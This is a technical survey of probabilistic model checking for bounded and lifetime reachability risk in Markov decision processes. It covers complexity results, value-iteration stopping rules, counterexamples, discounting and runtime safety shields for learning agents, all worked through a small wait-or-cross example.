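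The problem is hard for two reasons. First, the numbers can get very long, because a probability may shrink at every step. Under "always wait", the exact risk within k steps has 2k decimal places, so the risk within a million steps has two million. In practice, programs round the numbers and accept a small error. Second, the best policy may have no short description. In the running example it has one, which is to leave when 12 or more steps remain, wait when 2 to 11 remain, and leave when one remains. Balaji and colleagues conclude that one cannot rely on such a simple pattern in general, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different are the same.

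The theorem concerns the best first action. Balaji and colleagues leave open how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given threshold, which is the test for whether a state is "possibly dangerous".

Haase and Kiefer study thresholds directly, but with costs that can be large numbers written in binary. They ask, for example, whether a traveller from Copenhagen can reach Kyoto within 15 hours with probability above 0.9 when a connection through Singapore may be late. In the table, the rows on budgets give their results, and the rows on steps give results that Balaji and colleagues prove or cite. Difficulty increases from polynomial time through PP and PSPACE to EXPTIME, and PP includes all problems in NP.

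| Question, with k or the budget in binary | Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach the target within k steps with probability 1? | MDP | polynomial time |
| Can a policy be in the target after exactly k steps with probability 1? | MDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this action the best first step for reaching the target within k steps? | MDP | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is the probability of staying within the budget at least τ? | Markov chain without loops | PP-complete |
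| Is the probability of staying within the budget at least τ? | any Markov chain | at least PP-hard, at most PSPACE |
| Can a policy stay within the budget with probability at least τ? | MDP without loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a policy stay within the budget with probability at least τ? | any MDP | at least PSPACE-hard, at most EXPTIME |

These results matter when the step limit is enormous compared with the size of the model. For a limit of 20 or even 10,000 steps, the simple recursion is fast as long as the model fits into memory.

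### Models that are too large to list

Models often don't fit into memory, because the number of states multiplies with every component. Ten components with ten states each can together have ten billion states. PRISM can store such a model as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), a graph that represents identical parts of a large table only once. Each pass of the recursion then operates on the graph instead of on individual states. This works well if the model is regular enough.

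In *Symbolic Approximation of the Bounded Reachability Probability in Large Markov Chains*, Rabe, Wintersteiger and colleagues search for large groups of sequences of random outcomes over the k steps that all lead to the target, without storing any values for states. In their introductory example, a number x starts at 0, and in each of eight steps it either increases by 1 or doubles, with equal probability. The goal is to find the probability that x is below 20 at the end.

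If the first three steps are all doublings, x is still 0, and the other five steps cannot raise it above 16. There are 32 such sequences out of 256, so they contribute a probability of 1/8. Another group of sequences starts with an increase, continues with any four outcomes, and ends with three increases. These sequences give x a value of at most 16 + 3 = 19 and contribute another 1/16. The two groups have no sequence in common, so the probability is at least 3/16.

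Their program, pZ3, finds such groups with an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It starts with one sequence that leads to the target and looks for the largest group around it in which every sequence leads there. It then adds the group's probability to the total and repeats the search until the total reaches the threshold.

Rabe and colleagues compared pZ3 with PRISM's MTBDD engine on PRISM's own test models, with two hours and two gigabytes of memory per run. PRISM was clearly better on small and medium-sized models, but it ran out of time or memory on many of the large ones where pZ3 did not. One of these models had more than 10¹² states, all reachable within the step limit. pZ3 found 99% of the probability in an acceptable time for a protocol in which computers elect a leader, but only a fraction of it for some other models.

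The total only grows towards the true probability, so it is a lower bound. If the target is a bad state, a lower bound can prove that the initial state is dangerous but not that it is safe. To prove safety, one can make the bad states absorbing and apply the method to the sequences that end outside them. If these have a total probability above 0.95, the risk is below 0.05. The method only works for Markov chains, so applying it to an MDP requires fixing a policy first.

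For MDPs, another approach is to keep a lower and an upper bound on the value of each state and to improve them only where this is useful. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does this even for models with a continuum of states, such as all positions of a robot. To handle a step limit, the algorithm keeps separate bounds for each number of steps left and updates those for i steps from those for i − 1. It can often reach a verdict long before the bounds meet. In the running example with k = 5 and α = 0.05, the plan of leaving and crossing raises the lower bound on pmax(A, 5) to 0.1, which is above α. This shows that A is possibly dangerous without considering any plan that involves waiting.

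Another way to deal with a very large model is to simulate many runs and estimate the probability from them.

### Explaining a violated bound

If a system can violate the requirement "never reach a bad state", a model checker can prove it by printing a path to a bad state. For a probabilistic requirement, one path is often not enough, because the requirement allows some paths to reach a bad state. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* therefore defines a counterexample as a set of paths that lead to a bad state under a single policy and whose total probability exceeds the bound.

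The restriction to one policy matters because no agent can follow two different plans in the same run. Leaving at once and failing to cross has probability 0.1, and waiting once, then leaving and failing to cross, has probability 0.099. Their sum, 0.199, exceeds even the largest risk within five steps, 0.1267.

With k = 5, A violates P<0.05[F≤5 bad]. The single path A –leave→ C –cross→ B is enough to show this, because it has probability 0.1. If the bound were 0.12, only the riskiest plan would violate it, and the explanation would need all four of that plan's paths to B.

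| Path to B under the riskiest plan | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three times, leave, fail to cross | 0.0970 | 0.0970 |
| Fail on the first wait | 0.0100 | 0.1070 |
| Fail on the second wait | 0.0099 | 0.1169 |
| Fail on the third wait | 0.0098 | 0.1267 |

Such a set is most useful when it is small. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) calls a counterexample "most indicative" if it has the fewest paths and, among counterexamples with that many paths, the highest total probability.

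The recursion does not produce these paths, since it keeps only one number per state. Finding them takes dedicated algorithms (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014, *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*). *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) reduces the task for Markov chains to a shortest-path problem. If the length of a transition is the negative logarithm of its probability, then multiplying probabilities becomes adding lengths, and the most probable path is the shortest one. The step limit becomes a limit on the number of transitions in the path. An algorithm can then find a smallest counterexample by listing paths in order of increasing length until their total probability exceeds the bound.

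The list of paths can get long. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) questions whether such a set is always a comprehensible explanation, and gives the example of a system that goes round a loop with a small chance of leaving it each time. "Always wait" behaves in the same way. Showing that its risk within 100 steps is above 0.5 takes at least 69 paths, with 2,415 transitions in total, and they show only that the agent waits too often. Without a step limit, there may be no finite counterexample. If the agent waits for ever, its risk is 1, which violates a bound of "less than 1", but any finite set of paths has a total probability below 1. With a step limit this cannot happen, because a finite model has only finitely many paths of at most k steps.

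Damman (2008) found in *Representing PCTL counterexamples* that the number of paths can grow exponentially in practice, and proposed two remedies. The first merges states that behave identically, then searches for paths. The second summarises paths with regular expressions, which can describe any number of rounds through a loop in one line. The 69 paths above then become "wait some number of times in A, then move to B".

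A set of paths under one policy can explain why a state is possibly dangerous, but explaining why a state is unavoidably dangerous, as A is for k = 7 and α = 0.05, requires covering every policy. The recursion does this with a shorter argument. Waiting in A carries a risk of at least 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0490 ≈ 0.0585, leaving carries a risk of 0.1, and there is no other action, so the risk exceeds α under every policy.

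## How the bounded property differs from never reaching a bad state

A requirement such as "the robot never hits anybody" has no time limit. Checking it requires the probability of F bad, the event that a path ever reaches a bad state, which verification texts call unbounded reachability. Avni and colleagues define this event as the union of the bounded events over all step limits, because a path reaches a bad state at some time exactly when it does so within k steps for some k. The lifetime risk pσ(s, ∞) is the probability of the unbounded event from state s under policy σ, and pmax(s, ∞) and pmin(s, ∞) are the largest and smallest lifetime risks over all policies.

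Under a fixed policy, the k-step risk converges to the lifetime risk from below as k grows. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2016) states this even for models with a continuum of states. In a finite MDP, the largest and smallest risks over all policies also converge this way. In A, the smallest risk reaches its limit of 0.1 at k = 12. The largest is 0.994 at k = 500 and approaches 1 but never reaches it.

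If an agent has infinitely many actions, the smallest risk of entering a bad state within k steps may not converge to the smallest lifetime risk as k grows. Suppose the agent begins by choosing a whole number n and then enters a bad state after n steps. For every k, it can choose an n greater than k, so the smallest k-step risk is always 0, but every choice has a lifetime risk of 1.

Because the k-step risk converges to the lifetime risk as k grows, the recursion that counts down the steps also works for the unbounded problem. This method, called value iteration, computes the risk for one step, two steps, three steps and so on until the values seem to have settled.

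### Small risks that recur for ever

An agent that always waits in A has a lifetime risk of 1. Reducing the risk of each wait from 1% to 0.1% would lower the risk within 100 steps from 0.634 to 0.095, but the lifetime risk would still be 1. The same is true of any fixed risk that recurs forever, so lifetime risk cannot be used to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one if both keep running.

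Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010), in *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, encountered this problem with a control system that has two sensors, a main processing unit and a backup. They state that over infinite runs the probability of a hazard is 1 if the hazard can occur and 0 if it cannot. This is true of a system that stays exposed to failures for as long as it runs, but an agent that leaves A at once has a lifetime risk of 0.1, because nothing more can go wrong after it reaches the exit.

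Güdemann and Ortmeier therefore compute the probability of a hazard within one hour of operation. Their system takes a step every 10 milliseconds, so k is 360,000, and the calculation took about 140 seconds. They assume that most components fail at a rate of 0.01 per hour, which they convert to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per step. Anyone who shortens the steps to 5 milliseconds has to halve the failure probability per step and double k so that the result still covers one hour.

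They also distinguish failures that can happen at any time, such as a sensor losing its signal, from failures that can happen only when a component has to do something, such as switching on the backup. In the running example, waiting carries the first kind of risk, which means little unless a period of time is specified. Crossing carries the second kind, and the risk of a single crossing is 10% however long it takes.

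### Why the best policy no longer has to count

Without a step limit, some deterministic, memoryless policy achieves the largest lifetime risk, and another achieves the smallest. An agent that has waited in A and survived is in the same situation as before, so if waiting was the best choice then, it still is. With a step limit, the situation changes because fewer steps are left.

To find both extremes for A, it is therefore enough to compare "always wait", with a lifetime risk of 1, and "leave at once", with 0.1. Every other policy lies in between. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin on every visit to A has a lifetime risk x that satisfies

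x = 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.99x) + 0.5 × 0.1,

which gives about 0.109.

Larger models have too many memoryless policies to compare, but a program can improve one policy step by step. Forejt and colleagues call this method policy iteration. To minimise the risk in the running example, a program might start with "always wait" and compute lifetime risks of 1 in A and 0.1 in C. Leaving A leads to C, where the risk is lower, so the program switches the action in A to "leave". It then recomputes the risks, finds nothing to improve and stops.

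Finding a policy with the largest lifetime risk requires more care. Suppose that C had a second action, "idle", which keeps the agent in C. The largest risk in C would still be 0.1, so idling would look as good as crossing, but an agent that idles forever never reaches B. A program that reads the policy off the final values could therefore choose to idle. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by replacing the stored action only if the new one is strictly better. A step limit removes the problem, because each idle step uses up one of the remaining steps and a policy that counts them can cross while enough are left.

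### When to stop computing

With a limit of k steps, the recursion ends after k rounds, and the result is exact apart from rounding. The recursion for the unbounded problem has no final round.

One way to get an exact answer is linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under a set of linear conditions. To find the smallest lifetime risks in the running example, a solver fixes the risk at 1 in B and 0 in G, and then maximises x_A + x_C subject to

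x_A ≤ 0.99 · x_A + 0.01, x_A ≤ x_C, x_C ≤ 0.1.

Each action has one condition. The solution is 0.1 for both states. In theory, linear programming takes polynomial time, while value iteration can need exponentially many rounds, as *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* notes. In practice, value iteration is often much faster. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their timing comparison because it could not handle models of that size.

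Whether the largest or smallest lifetime risk is exactly 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so a program can find out by searching the model's graph, without numerical calculation. A model checker can establish this way that the largest lifetime risk in A is 1, although the k-step risks never reach 1.

For the remaining states, programs traditionally stop value iteration when no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round. Forejt and colleagues give an example showing that the result can be wrong by more than the tolerance. A system prepares a task and then chooses between two procedures. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds or fails with equal probability. The best policy always uses the safe procedure and succeeds with probability 0.3/(0.3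 + 0.1) = 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.001, value iteration stops after 23 rounds and returns 0.74849 for the initial state, which is 0.00151 too low. Each attempt removes only 40% of the remaining error, so the error left is larger than the last change.

The error can be much bigger if probability moves slowly through the model. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP for which the correct answer is again 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both PRISM and another model checker, Storm, returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance.

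Stopping too early when computing the probability of a bad event makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose a program computes the smallest lifetime risk in A with a tolerance of 0.01. The value rises by about 0.01 per round, so the program stops after at most three rounds and returns at most 0.0199, a fifth of the true risk. With α = 0.05, it would wrongly report that an agent can keep its lifetime risk below the threshold.

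According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. Two groups then independently found one, now known as interval iteration. This method runs value iteration twice, once from values certainly too low and once from values certainly too high. The true value always lies between the two results, so the model checker can stop when they are close enough.

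For the smallest risk in A, the upper value starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 in the second round, while the lower value takes 12 rounds to reach 0.1. If the agent could idle in C, the method would fail to find the largest risk there. The upper value would stay at 1, because idling returns the agent to C, where the upper value is already 1. Programs therefore look for end components, which are parts of the model where an agent can stay for ever, and merge each into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. C would then have only the action "cross", and its upper value would fall to 0.1.

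Interval iteration can be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's example it took about 300,000 rounds. Their alternative uses the k-step risks to estimate what can still happen later. For a Markov chain, let x(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. Let y(s) be the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps, which means that the system has reached neither a bad state nor a state from which it can never reach one. If M is the largest lifetime risk in any undecided state, then in that state

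M ≤ x + y · M, and so M ≤ x/(1 − y).

The largest value of x/(1 − y) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound u on the risk after the first k steps, and the smallest value is a lower bound l. This gives

x(s) + y(s) · l ≤ p(s, ∞) ≤ x(s) + y(s) · u.

For the agent that tosses a coin on every visit to A, with k = 2, x is 0.0575 and y is 0.4925 in A, so x/(1 − y) is about 0.1133. In C this ratio is 0.1, because the crossing is over after one step. The lifetime risk in A therefore lies between 0.1067 and 0.1133, and the true value is about 0.1089. After the same two rounds, interval iteration only shows that the risk lies between 0.0575 and 0.55.

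In an MDP, the best policy can change as the upper bound falls, so the algorithm must also track the bounds for which its current choices remain the best. Quatmann and Katoen tested it on 130 combinations of models and properties. It needed fewer rounds than interval iteration on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) extends such rules to a harder model, games in which two opponents choose their actions at the same time.

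### Danger just past the bound

For k up to 11, the safest plan in A makes the crossing just after the k steps that the property counts. The next table compares the safest plan's risk within k steps with its lifetime risk.

| k | Safest plan for k steps | Risk within k steps | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait once, then leave | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 5 | Wait four times, then leave | 0.0394 | 0.1355 |
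| 8 | Wait seven times, then leave | 0.0679 | 0.1611 |
| 11 | Wait ten times, then leave | 0.0956 | 0.1861 |
| 12 | Leave at once | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At k = 11, the plan with the smallest 11-step risk has almost twice the lifetime risk of leaving at once. It is also the riskiest plan over 12 steps, because the crossing then falls within the steps counted. For every smaller k in the table, the safest plan over k steps is likewise the riskiest over k + 1.

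When k is 12 or more, the safest plan is also the best policy with no step limit. A large enough k therefore removes the problem, but how large depends on the model. If each wait had a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the agent would put off the crossing for every k up to 106.

Another remedy is to add a penalty that depends on the agent's state when the steps run out. Quatmann and Katoen's upper bound has this form, since it adds the probability of being undecided multiplied by an upper bound on the later risk. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 in both A and C. Over five steps, leaving at once gives a total of 0.1, while waiting four times and then leaving gives 0.0394 + 0.9606 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1355, so the agent leaves at once. But the designer needs a reasonable estimate of the lifetime risk to set the penalty.

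### What one property implies about the other

The k-step risk is a lower bound on the lifetime risk, so a state that is dangerous within k steps is also dangerous with no step limit, for the same α and the same reading of "dangerous". However, a k-step risk below α does not show that the lifetime risk is below α.

To bound the lifetime risk from above, one also needs to know how likely it is that the outcome is still open. For any policy,

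pσ(s, ∞) − pσ(s, k) ≤ the probability of being undecided after k steps.

In A, the agent is most likely to keep the outcome open by waiting k − 1 times and then leaving, which keeps it open with probability 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. The k-step risk and the lifetime risk differ by at most this amount under every policy, and the same bound applies to the largest and smallest risks. At k = 5 the bound is 0.9606, so the five-step risk is a poor guide to the lifetime risk. The bound does not fall below 0.01 until k = 460. If the agent could idle in C, the outcome could stay open forever and the bound would remain at 1.

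Checking n − 1 steps is enough to decide whether a model with n states has any risk of reaching a bad state, because the shortest path to a bad state visits no state twice. The same number of steps is enough to decide whether every policy has some risk. Each time k increases by one, the set of states from which every policy has a nonzero risk within k steps either grows or stops growing for good, and it can grow at most n − 1 times.

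The running example has four states, so three steps are enough to answer both questions, but not to determine what happens at other thresholds. With α = 0.9, A is possibly dangerous when there is no step limit, but with a limit of k steps it is possibly dangerous only if k ≥ 221. With α = 1, A is possibly dangerous when there is no step limit, but not for any finite k.

Polgreen, Brain and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction*, define a "danger state" as any state from which the system can eventually fail. By this definition, both A and C are danger states if the agent may choose any action, whatever the value of α. To compare the lifetime risk with a threshold, their algorithm searches backwards from the failures for danger states, updating a lower and an upper bound on the risk as it goes. It stops once both bounds are on the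 same side of the threshold, so nobody has to choose k in advance. When failures were rare, it handled some models that PRISM could not.

### What one can settle in finite time

Since Leslie Lamport's work in 1977, computer scientists have divided requirements into safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). In the usual formal definition, a requirement on a single run is a safety property if every violation occurs after finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it.

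Never reaching a bad state fits this definition. Tkachev and colleagues discuss a power network in which two towns have their own wind farms and storage and share a nuclear plant. One requirement is that the stored energy always stays within a given range. A single day outside the range refutes this, but no finite number of days within it can confirm it. The opposite event, reaching a bad state at some time, is co-safe because one bad day confirms it.

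With a step limit of k, the first k steps show whether a run satisfies the requirement or violates it. Tkachev and colleagues cite a result that a fixed number of steps can always decide a requirement exactly when every violation and every success shows up in finite time.

The classification depends only on the observed labels, not on what an observer may know about the system. An observer who has the model of the running example can confirm "never bad" as soon as the agent arrives in G, because the model has no way out of G. But while the agent keeps waiting in A, even this observer can neither confirm "never bad" nor rule it out.

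A requirement on a probability concerns all runs together, so it needs its own definition of safety. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, unfold a Markov chain into a tree that contains every possible run and its probability. They call a requirement a safety property if, for every tree that violates it, the part down to some finite depth ensures the violation however the tree continues. They prove that these are exactly the requirements whose violations can always be shown with a finite part of the tree.

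Under this definition, the choice between "at most" and "less than" matters:

| Requirement on the lifetime risk | Class | Can a finite part of the tree prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| P≤0.5[F bad] | safety | always |
| P<0.5[F bad] | neither safety nor liveness | sometimes |
| P≥0.5[F bad] | liveness | never |

If the lifetime risk is above 0.5, finitely many paths to a bad state have a total probability above 0.5, which refutes P≤0.5[F bad]. If the risk is exactly 0.5, P<0.5[F bad] is false, but there may be no finite counterexample, as with the agent that waits for ever and violates a bound of "less than 1". No finite tree can refute P≥0.5[F bad], because every branch that is still open could go on to reach a bad state. Katoen and colleagues also prove that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property.

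Their logic has no step limits, but their definition of a safety property also covers requirements that have them. The first k levels of the tree exactly determine the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. P<0.5[F≤k bad], P≤0.5[F≤k bad] and P≥0.5[F≤k bad] are therefore all safety properties, and a finite part of the tree is enough to prove each one true or false. This matters for methods that observe or simulate a system, because they only have access to runs of finite length.

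### Discounting as a random time limit

Researchers who work on planning and reinforcement learning often use a discount factor in place of a fixed limit. In the discounted cost that Tkachev and colleagues define, a cost that arises after t steps counts γᵗ times its value, where γ is usually slightly below 1. If the only cost is 1 on the first arrival in a bad state, the expected discounted cost is

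d(s) = the sum over all t of γᵗ · (the probability of first reaching a bad state at step t).

This is also the probability of reaching a bad state before a random deadline, if the process continues with probability γ before every step and otherwise ends. The process then takes γ/(1 − γ) steps on average, for example 4 if γ = 0.8 and 19 if γ = 0.95. Equivalently, d(s) is a weighted average of the k-step risks for all k, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on the k-step risk.

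The random deadline is memoryless, so the expected time left is the same after every step. A memoryless policy can therefore be optimal, as in the unbounded problem, and there is no fixed last step on which the agent could leave A so that the crossing isn't counted.

But discounting can still hide later danger. If the agent leaves at once, the discounted risk is 0.1γ². If it always waits, the discounted risk is 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ). With γ = 0.8, these are 0.064 and 0.038, so the agent should always wait, although its lifetime risk is then 1. With γ = 0.95, they are 0.090 and 0.160, so it should leave. A discounted risk is also harder to interpret than a k-step risk, because a value of 0.038 is not the probability of an accident in any particular period unless operation ends at random in this way.

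### How fast the survival probability decays

*EigenSafe* takes another approach to systems that run indefinitely. Its starting point is that the probability of staying safe for ever is typically zero in every state, which makes it useless for comparing states. The method measures how fast the probability of survival falls. Under a fixed memoryless policy, the probability of surviving t steps from state s is approximately

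c · φ(s) · rᵗ

when t is large, where c is a constant. The number r rates the policy as a whole, and a value closer to 1 means a slower decay. The function φ rates the states, with higher values for safer ones. In mathematical terms, r is the largest eigenvalue of the operator that turns the survival probabilities for t steps into those for t + 1, and φ is the corresponding eigenfunction.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid. In each cell, an agent moves in a prescribed direction with probability 0.6, stays put with probability 0.1, and moves to each of the other neighbouring cells with probability 0.1. It fails if it enters a forbidden cell or leaves the map. The survival probabilities from three starting cells fall at different speeds at first, but eventually all shrink by the same factor, r, per step. The lasting differences between the three curves reflect φ.

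If an agent in A always waits, its probability of surviving t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so r = 0.99. If each wait were a tenth as risky, r would be 0.999. The decay rate therefore distinguishes two policies that both have a lifetime risk of 1.

The rate r is less informative for systems in which an agent can become permanently safe. The theory assumes that an agent can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, but the running example violates this assumption because nothing leads out of G. If the agent leaves at once, its probability of survival falls to 0.9 and stays there, which gives r = 1. The rate would still be 1 if 99 out of 100 crossings failed, because the remaining agents would be safe forever. The approximation also applies to large t, so it cannot replace computing the risk in the next few steps.

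### Which form to use

The measures disagree about which of two simple policies is safer in A.

| Measure | Always wait | Leave at once | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk within 5 steps | 0.0490 | 0.1 | always wait |
| Risk within 100 steps | 0.634 | 0.1 | leave at once |
| Lifetime risk | 1 | 0.1 | leave at once |
| Discounted risk, γ = 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.064 | always wait |
| Discounted risk, γ = 0.95 | 0.160 | 0.090 | leave at once |
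| Decay rate r of survival | 0.99 | 1 | leave at once |

If the system really stops after a known time, as on a one-hour flight, the bounded risk is the right measure and later dangers don't matter. If somebody will switch the agent off after five steps in A, it should wait. The bounded risk is also the right measure if a person takes over after k steps and can still prevent the accident, though in the middle of a crossing it may be too late.

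The lifetime risk suits tasks that end on their own, such as a delivery or a single run of a protocol, especially if nobody knows how long they will take. It also covers dangers that an agent could otherwise postpone until after the deadline. For a machine that runs for years with a small risk every day, the lifetime risk is usually 1, so it is useless as a requirement. An engineer can instead limit the risk per day or per year, and use the decay rate to compare policies over longer periods.

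The bound needs more thought when an algorithm chooses the policy than when an engineer is only checking an existing one. A short bound leaves a fixed policy's later risks unmeasured but doesn't change the policy. An optimiser given the same bound may delay the danger until just after it ends, as the agent in A does for every k up to 11. Computing the chosen policy's lifetime risk as well would reveal the delay, because at k = 11 that risk is 0.1861, while leaving at once would give 0.1.

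## What checking the property at every step does and does not guarantee

Engineers can also use a bounded property while a system is running. A shield checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if the risk is too high, so the agent can be an untested neural network that is still learning. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for learning agents whose requirements must hold with certainty. According to *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed the first shield for MDPs that looks a limited number of steps ahead.

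### The rule for allowing an action

The shield allows action a in state s if

the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · pmin(s′, k − 1) < α.

The left side is the smallest possible risk within k steps for an agent whose first action is a. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, this risk is 0.0394 for waiting in A and 0.1 for leaving, so the shield allows waiting and blocks leaving.

The rule uses the smallest risk because the shield can still intervene later. If it used the largest risk, waiting would have a value of 0.1267 and the shield would block both actions, even though an agent in A can keep its five-step risk below α.

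### When no action passes

In C, the only action has a risk of 0.1, so no action passes with α = 0.05. An agent can end up in such a state even if the shield allowed all of its earlier actions. With k = 1, for instance, leaving A passes because the agent cannot reach B in that step, but the agent is then in C. A larger k doesn't always prevent this, because the rule averages over the next states. An action that led to C with probability 0.3 and otherwise to G would have a risk of 0.03 and would pass.

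The designer therefore needs a fallback. The shield can let the agent take the action with the smallest risk or, if stopping is safe, stop the system and call a person.

A relative threshold avoids the problem, because the safest action always passes. For a given λ between 0 and 1, the shield then allows a if

the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · (1 − pmin(s′, k − 1)) ≥ λ · (1 − pmin(s, k)).

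*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes a version that compares risks instead of chances of staying safe. The difference matters when risks are small. An action with a risk of 0.1% is ten times as risky as one with a risk of 0.01%, but its chance of staying safe is still more than 99.9% of the safer action's. If the safest action has no risk, comparing risks by ratio blocks every action that has any.

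### How the allowed risks add up

With k = 5 and α = 0.05, an agent in A can only wait, because the shield blocks leaving at every step. It reaches B within 100 steps with probability 0.634, and its lifetime risk is 1. Without the shield, it could leave immediately with a lifetime risk of 0.1.

One cause is that the check evaluates a plan the agent never carries out. The value 0.0394 is for waiting four times and then leaving, but when the time comes to leave, the shield checks the next five steps again and blocks leaving.

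The other cause is that every check allows the full risk α again, however much risk the agent has already taken. Looking further ahead does not solve this. The next table gives the values for several shields in A, with the safest action as the fallback.

| k | α | Value of waiting | Value of leaving | What the agent may do | Largest risk within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0394 | 0.1 | wait | 0.634 |
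| 7 | 0.05 | 0.0585 | 0.1 | wait, as the fallback | 0.634 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.1047 | 0.1 | leave, as the fallback | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.1047 | 0.1 | either | 0.664 |
| no limit | 0.15 | 0.109 | 0.1 | either | 0.664 |

The last row uses lifetime risks, so the agent cannot postpone the crossing past the end of the period. Waiting still passes the check every time, because an agent that waits once and then leaves has a lifetime risk of 0.109. The check is correct about that plan, but an agent that waits again after every check has a lifetime risk of 1. A relative threshold has the same weakness. With lifetime risks, waiting preserves 99% of the best chance of staying safe, so a shield with λ = 0.95 always allows it.

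The repeated check does guarantee something about the next step. The k-step risk includes the risk of the next step, so if an action passes, the agent enters a bad state in that step with probability below α. If an action passes at every step, the total risk over T steps is therefore less than

1 − (1 − α)ᵀ.

For α = 0.05 and T = 100, this bound is 0.994, which is almost useless, but we can hardly improve it without knowing more about the model. Suppose that at each step an agent can either stop safely or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.049 and otherwise changes nothing. The gamble passes every check, but an agent that takes it 100 times fails with probability 0.993.

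The check also guarantees that if a person or a backup program takes over immediately after an allowed action and follows the safest plan, the risk over the k steps that began with that action is below α. This is valuable if a takeover is likely, but it does not limit the risk if the agent keeps acting without one.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask whether a better shield could limit the total risk without blocking anything unnecessarily. They require P≤ν[F bad] from the initial state, which bounds the lifetime risk by some threshold ν, with no limit on steps. Their shields may use the whole history and the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

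A shield is safe if every agent that uses it meets the requirement. It is maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would have met the requirement without it. For ν = 0, Alshiekh's classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive. It allows an action if the agent can still avoid all bad states with certainty afterwards, and any agent that always chooses such actions stays safe.

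Heck and colleagues prove that, for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield with both properties. Their example for ν = 0.5 has five states. From the initial state, the system moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In either state, the agent can choose a safe action or one that leads straight to a bad state.

| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Total risk | Meets the requirement? |
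|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| bad | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | bad | 0.5 | yes |
| bad | bad | 1 | no |

Suppose the system has moved to s₁ and the agent proposes the bad action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with an agent that is acceptable because it would have chosen the safe action in s₂. If the shield allows the action, it must block the bad action in s₂, which interferes with an agent that would have been safe in s₁. The shield cannot distinguish these agents because it observes only the agent's actions on the path that occurs, while the requirement concerns all paths together.

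A step limit would not help here, since every run in the example ends after two steps. The same argument therefore rules out a shield that is both safe and maximally permissive when risk is measured from the start with a limit of two or more steps.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield does not know what the agent would have done on other paths, it has to work with an assumption. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield uses the best case, in which the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken along its path. At each step it adds

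(probability of the path so far) × (smallest lifetime risk after the chosen action − smallest lifetime risk before it).

The shield allows an action as long as the total added risk does not exceed ν minus the smallest lifetime risk at the start. In the running example with ν = 0.15, this limit is 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. The first wait in A adds 0.109 − 0.1 = 0.009, the second adds 0.99 × 0.009, and so on. The total is about 0.044 after five waits and would be about 0.053 after six, so the shield makes the agent leave after five. The agent's lifetime risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.144.

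The optimistic shield works here because the agent makes all its choices along a single path. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it does not guarantee safety. In the five-state example, it allows the bad action in both s₁ and s₂, so the total risk can be 1.

The pessimistic shield uses the worst case instead. It measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous possible agent, and lets the agent act freely only once this margin is enough to meet the requirement. In A, the most dangerous agent always waits and has a lifetime risk of 1, so waiting adds nothing to the margin and the shield makes the agent leave at once. In the five-state example, it blocks both bad actions. The shield is always safe but often blocks more than necessary.

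A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe. In the five-state example, one such shield allows the bad action in s₁ and blocks it in s₂, and another does the reverse. A designer can choose between them based on which action is more useful.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that produces one for every MDP. Their program starts from the classical shield and moves towards a saturated one by going through a log of decisions that the agent wanted to make. It allows a decision if even the most dangerous agent would still meet the requirement under the enlarged shield. The result depends on the order of the log, because allowing a useless risk early can prevent the program from allowing a valuable one later.

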